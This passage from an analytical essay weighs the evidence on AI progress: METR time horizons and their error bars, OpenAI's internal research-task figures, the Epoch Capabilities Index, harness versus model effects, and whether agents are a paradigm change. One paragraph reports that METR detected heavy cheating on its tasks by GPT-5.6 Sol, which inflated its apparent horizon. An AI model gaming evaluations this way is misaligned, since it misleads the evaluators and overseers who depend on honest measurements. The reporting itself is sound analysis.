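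The period that Thompson considers a break doesn't clearly stand out from the trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a rise in horizon from 5 to 12 hours in the two and a half months between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. At one doubling every 129 days, Opus 4.6 would have reached about 7.5 hours. But the 95% range for its horizon is 5.3 to 66 hours, so the result fits both a jump and the existing trend. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

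### How far to trust the horizons

Long tasks are the main weakness. After METR (2026) enlarged its test suite in January, the suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated how long the rest would take. The Decoder notes that only five of the 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer. METR therefore calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks.

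The way cheating is scored can also change the result many times over. METR (2026) detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. R&D World reports that Sol's horizon was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if those attempts were excluded, and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust.

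The growth rate seems more reliable than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. However, a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. METR (2026) found in March that another correction might lower frontier horizons by about 30%, but it couldn't rule out a reduction of anywhere from 0 to 60%.

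Steady exponential growth in the time horizon may not mean steady progress, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models had passed this range by early 2025, so some of the apparent acceleration around the first reasoning models may come from measuring progress in human time, but this can't explain the growth since then.

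### Agents at work in the laboratories

METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can usually score them. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* first criticizes the tasks for being unrealistic. Work inside AI labs is messier, and OpenAI has started to publish figures on it.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. If success fell with task length as in the example above, where k is 1, the horizon on such work would have nearly tripled in seven months, doubling about every four and a half months. That would be close to METR's pace, though two figures from one company can't establish a trend.

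Success rates varied widely around the average, depending on the task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing the code that serves models. Agents also often still need human help with longer tasks. More than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours required at least one human intervention, according to OpenAI's September figures, reported by Fortune (2026).

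Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such data should replace forecasts based on METR's chart. One projection puts the frontier horizon for 80% success at 26.7 hours in September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the horizon for OpenAI's internal work and 177 times the horizon for Google's, which would make them about 12 and 9 minutes. He also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the projection implies.

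The 26.7-hour figure is estimated from scores on another index, not measured by METR. An 80% success rate is also much harder to reach if some of the tasks that researchers hand over are impossible. If 15% are, an agent has to complete 94% of the others. Even so, a gap of more than a hundredfold is too large to dismiss. A business that needs reliable work should expect much less from an agent than its 50% horizon suggests.

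METR found that agents are weak at tasks that require judgment. It asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers, and the staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Agents have advanced most on tasks where a program can supply the reward, as one would expect if the training caused the advance.

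### Did progress jump?

The Epoch Capabilities Index depends less on any one set of tasks than METR's horizons do. Its best score began to rise almost twice as fast in 2024. Epoch AI put the rate since September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, at about 14 points a year. In November 2026 it reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, five points above the previous record, or about four months of progress at that rate. Fable 5.2 beat the trend, but the clearest acceleration in the index still came with reasoning models, before agents became widely useful.

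Progress in Anthropic's models may have sped up again more recently. METR assessed the company in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found that capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI speeding up research. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

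Model size is a partly different explanation. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong post, redraws METR's graph and suggests that Anthropic's scores jumped when it introduced Mythos, a larger family of models than Opus. A jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fits the points quite well. If that is right, the larger base model may have caused the jump, and agents that help with research may have caused some of the steeper slope. But there are only a few points, and dprkay had to guess which model some of them represent.

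Any claim about a jump also depends on the scale. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) points out that no measure of AI has equal units the way a thermometer does. Nobody knows whether going from 130 to 140 on an index is as large an improvement as going from 160 to 170. Stretching part of the scale can make steady progress look like acceleration, or the reverse. A sudden break would still appear after any smooth stretching, so it would be better evidence of a paradigm change than a curve that gradually steepens. The scores so far are too noisy to show such a break clearly.

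### The model or the harness?

If Thompson is right about the harness, the laboratories' new training matters less than they claim. Testing this would require running an older and a newer model in both an older and a newer harness. Thompson instead relies on timing. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 on 24 November, but people noticed the improvement in Claude Code only in December.

Developers may have needed a few weeks to try the model on long jobs. Thompson also says that OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, released on 18 December, was similarly capable. That was also a new model, so new models explain what happened at least as well as improved harnesses do.

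Changing only the harness has helped in some cases and made little difference in others. Anthropic stopped a model's mistakes with file paths by changing one tool, with no further training. But Kimi K3 scored almost the same on BrowseComp whether the harness condensed its record or let it grow to a million tokens. The effect probably depends on whether the harness removes an obstacle that the model can't get around by itself.

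METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) compared models instead. Participants had eight hours of their own working time to make a training script run faster, using either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, assigned at random. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast. This was a pilot with a single task, but it suggests that a better model can make a large difference even when a person is directing the work.

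Thompson's other evidence is how Microsoft sells Copilot. Customers can switch models in the Copilot chatbot, but the new agent, Copilot Cowork, comes with a particular model and harness, which he takes as a sign that agents need the two together. OpenClaw is a counterexample, since its users choose their own model. Training a model for its harness can help, as ROME's developers found, but that doesn't mean the harness is the main cause of progress. METR's horizons can't show whether it is, because METR chooses a suitable harness for each model.

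### The case against a paradigm change

The strongest objection to calling this a paradigm change is that frontier models still use the transformer design, introduced in 2017, with changes to its parts, and still learn first by predicting text. This continuity isn't decisive, because Kuhn observed that a new paradigm usually keeps much of the old one's vocabulary and equipment. But the continuity does put the burden of proof on people who claim a revolution.

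Tool use is also older than the label. Sang and colleagues trace it from single function calls, in which the model fills in a request for a program to carry out, to ReAct, a 2022 method that prompts a model to alternate between reasoning and acting. ReAct, whose lead author was Yao, used this agent loop before ChatGPT was released. Large-scale training to use the loop well came later. This supports the claim that the method changed, but the change took about three years.

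Many people still use AI mainly for chat. Thompson wrote in March 2026 that far more people use chatbots than agents, and even some people close to the research didn't use agents routinely. Fortune, citing OpenAI's September figures, reported that a few users were comfortable running many agents, while most used them "more sparingly and hesitantly". Thompson argues that a small number of people can direct a great many agents, so demand for computing power can grow enormously without most people changing their habits. This is a good argument about chips and revenue, but it doesn't show that the public has moved on from chat.

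Finally, most of the people announcing a new era sell agents. Willems once dismissed many agent start-ups as "VC-funded cron jobs", meaning scheduled programs that investors mistake for something cleverer. He now builds agent tools himself, though he still thinks the criticism isn't entirely wrong. Outside measurements help, but they aren't fully independent either. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic could redact the report on its research.

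Even with these objections, agents are a paradigm change in the industry's sense, because they brought a different test of success, a new shortage and a product that people use differently. They are not a paradigm change in Kuhn's sense, because researchers can still compare GPT-4o with o3 on one index and broadly agree on what the scores mean. Companies also train the same model to chat and to act, and no group of chatbot researchers is defending a rival account of what a good model is. The best candidate for a sharper break in this period is the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024, when reinforcement learning on checkable problems began to work at scale.

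### The change in size

Larger base models have a much weaker claim to being a paradigm change. They are still trained to predict the next token, as GPT-2 was, and still judged by their loss. Laboratories still train small models, fit a curve to the results and extend it to the full size. This is close to what Kuhn meant by normal science, in which researchers apply an accepted method to harder and harder cases. The main shortages, chips and good text, were the same when OpenAI trained GPT-4, although serving very large models has since made fast memory more important.

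Yang's account fits this change better than any of the divisions into eras. Muon, sparse attention and better balancing of experts all help laboratories go further in a direction they had already taken. Even the growth is a return to earlier practice after a pause.

Increasing model size may still have improved performance considerably. In Kaplan's comparison, GPT-4.5, which had a stronger base model, scored higher than GPT-4o. The jump at Mythos, if real, would be another example. A larger base model can also make reinforcement learning on hard tasks more productive. If size did help in these ways, some of the progress that people credit to the new paradigm came from continuing the old one.
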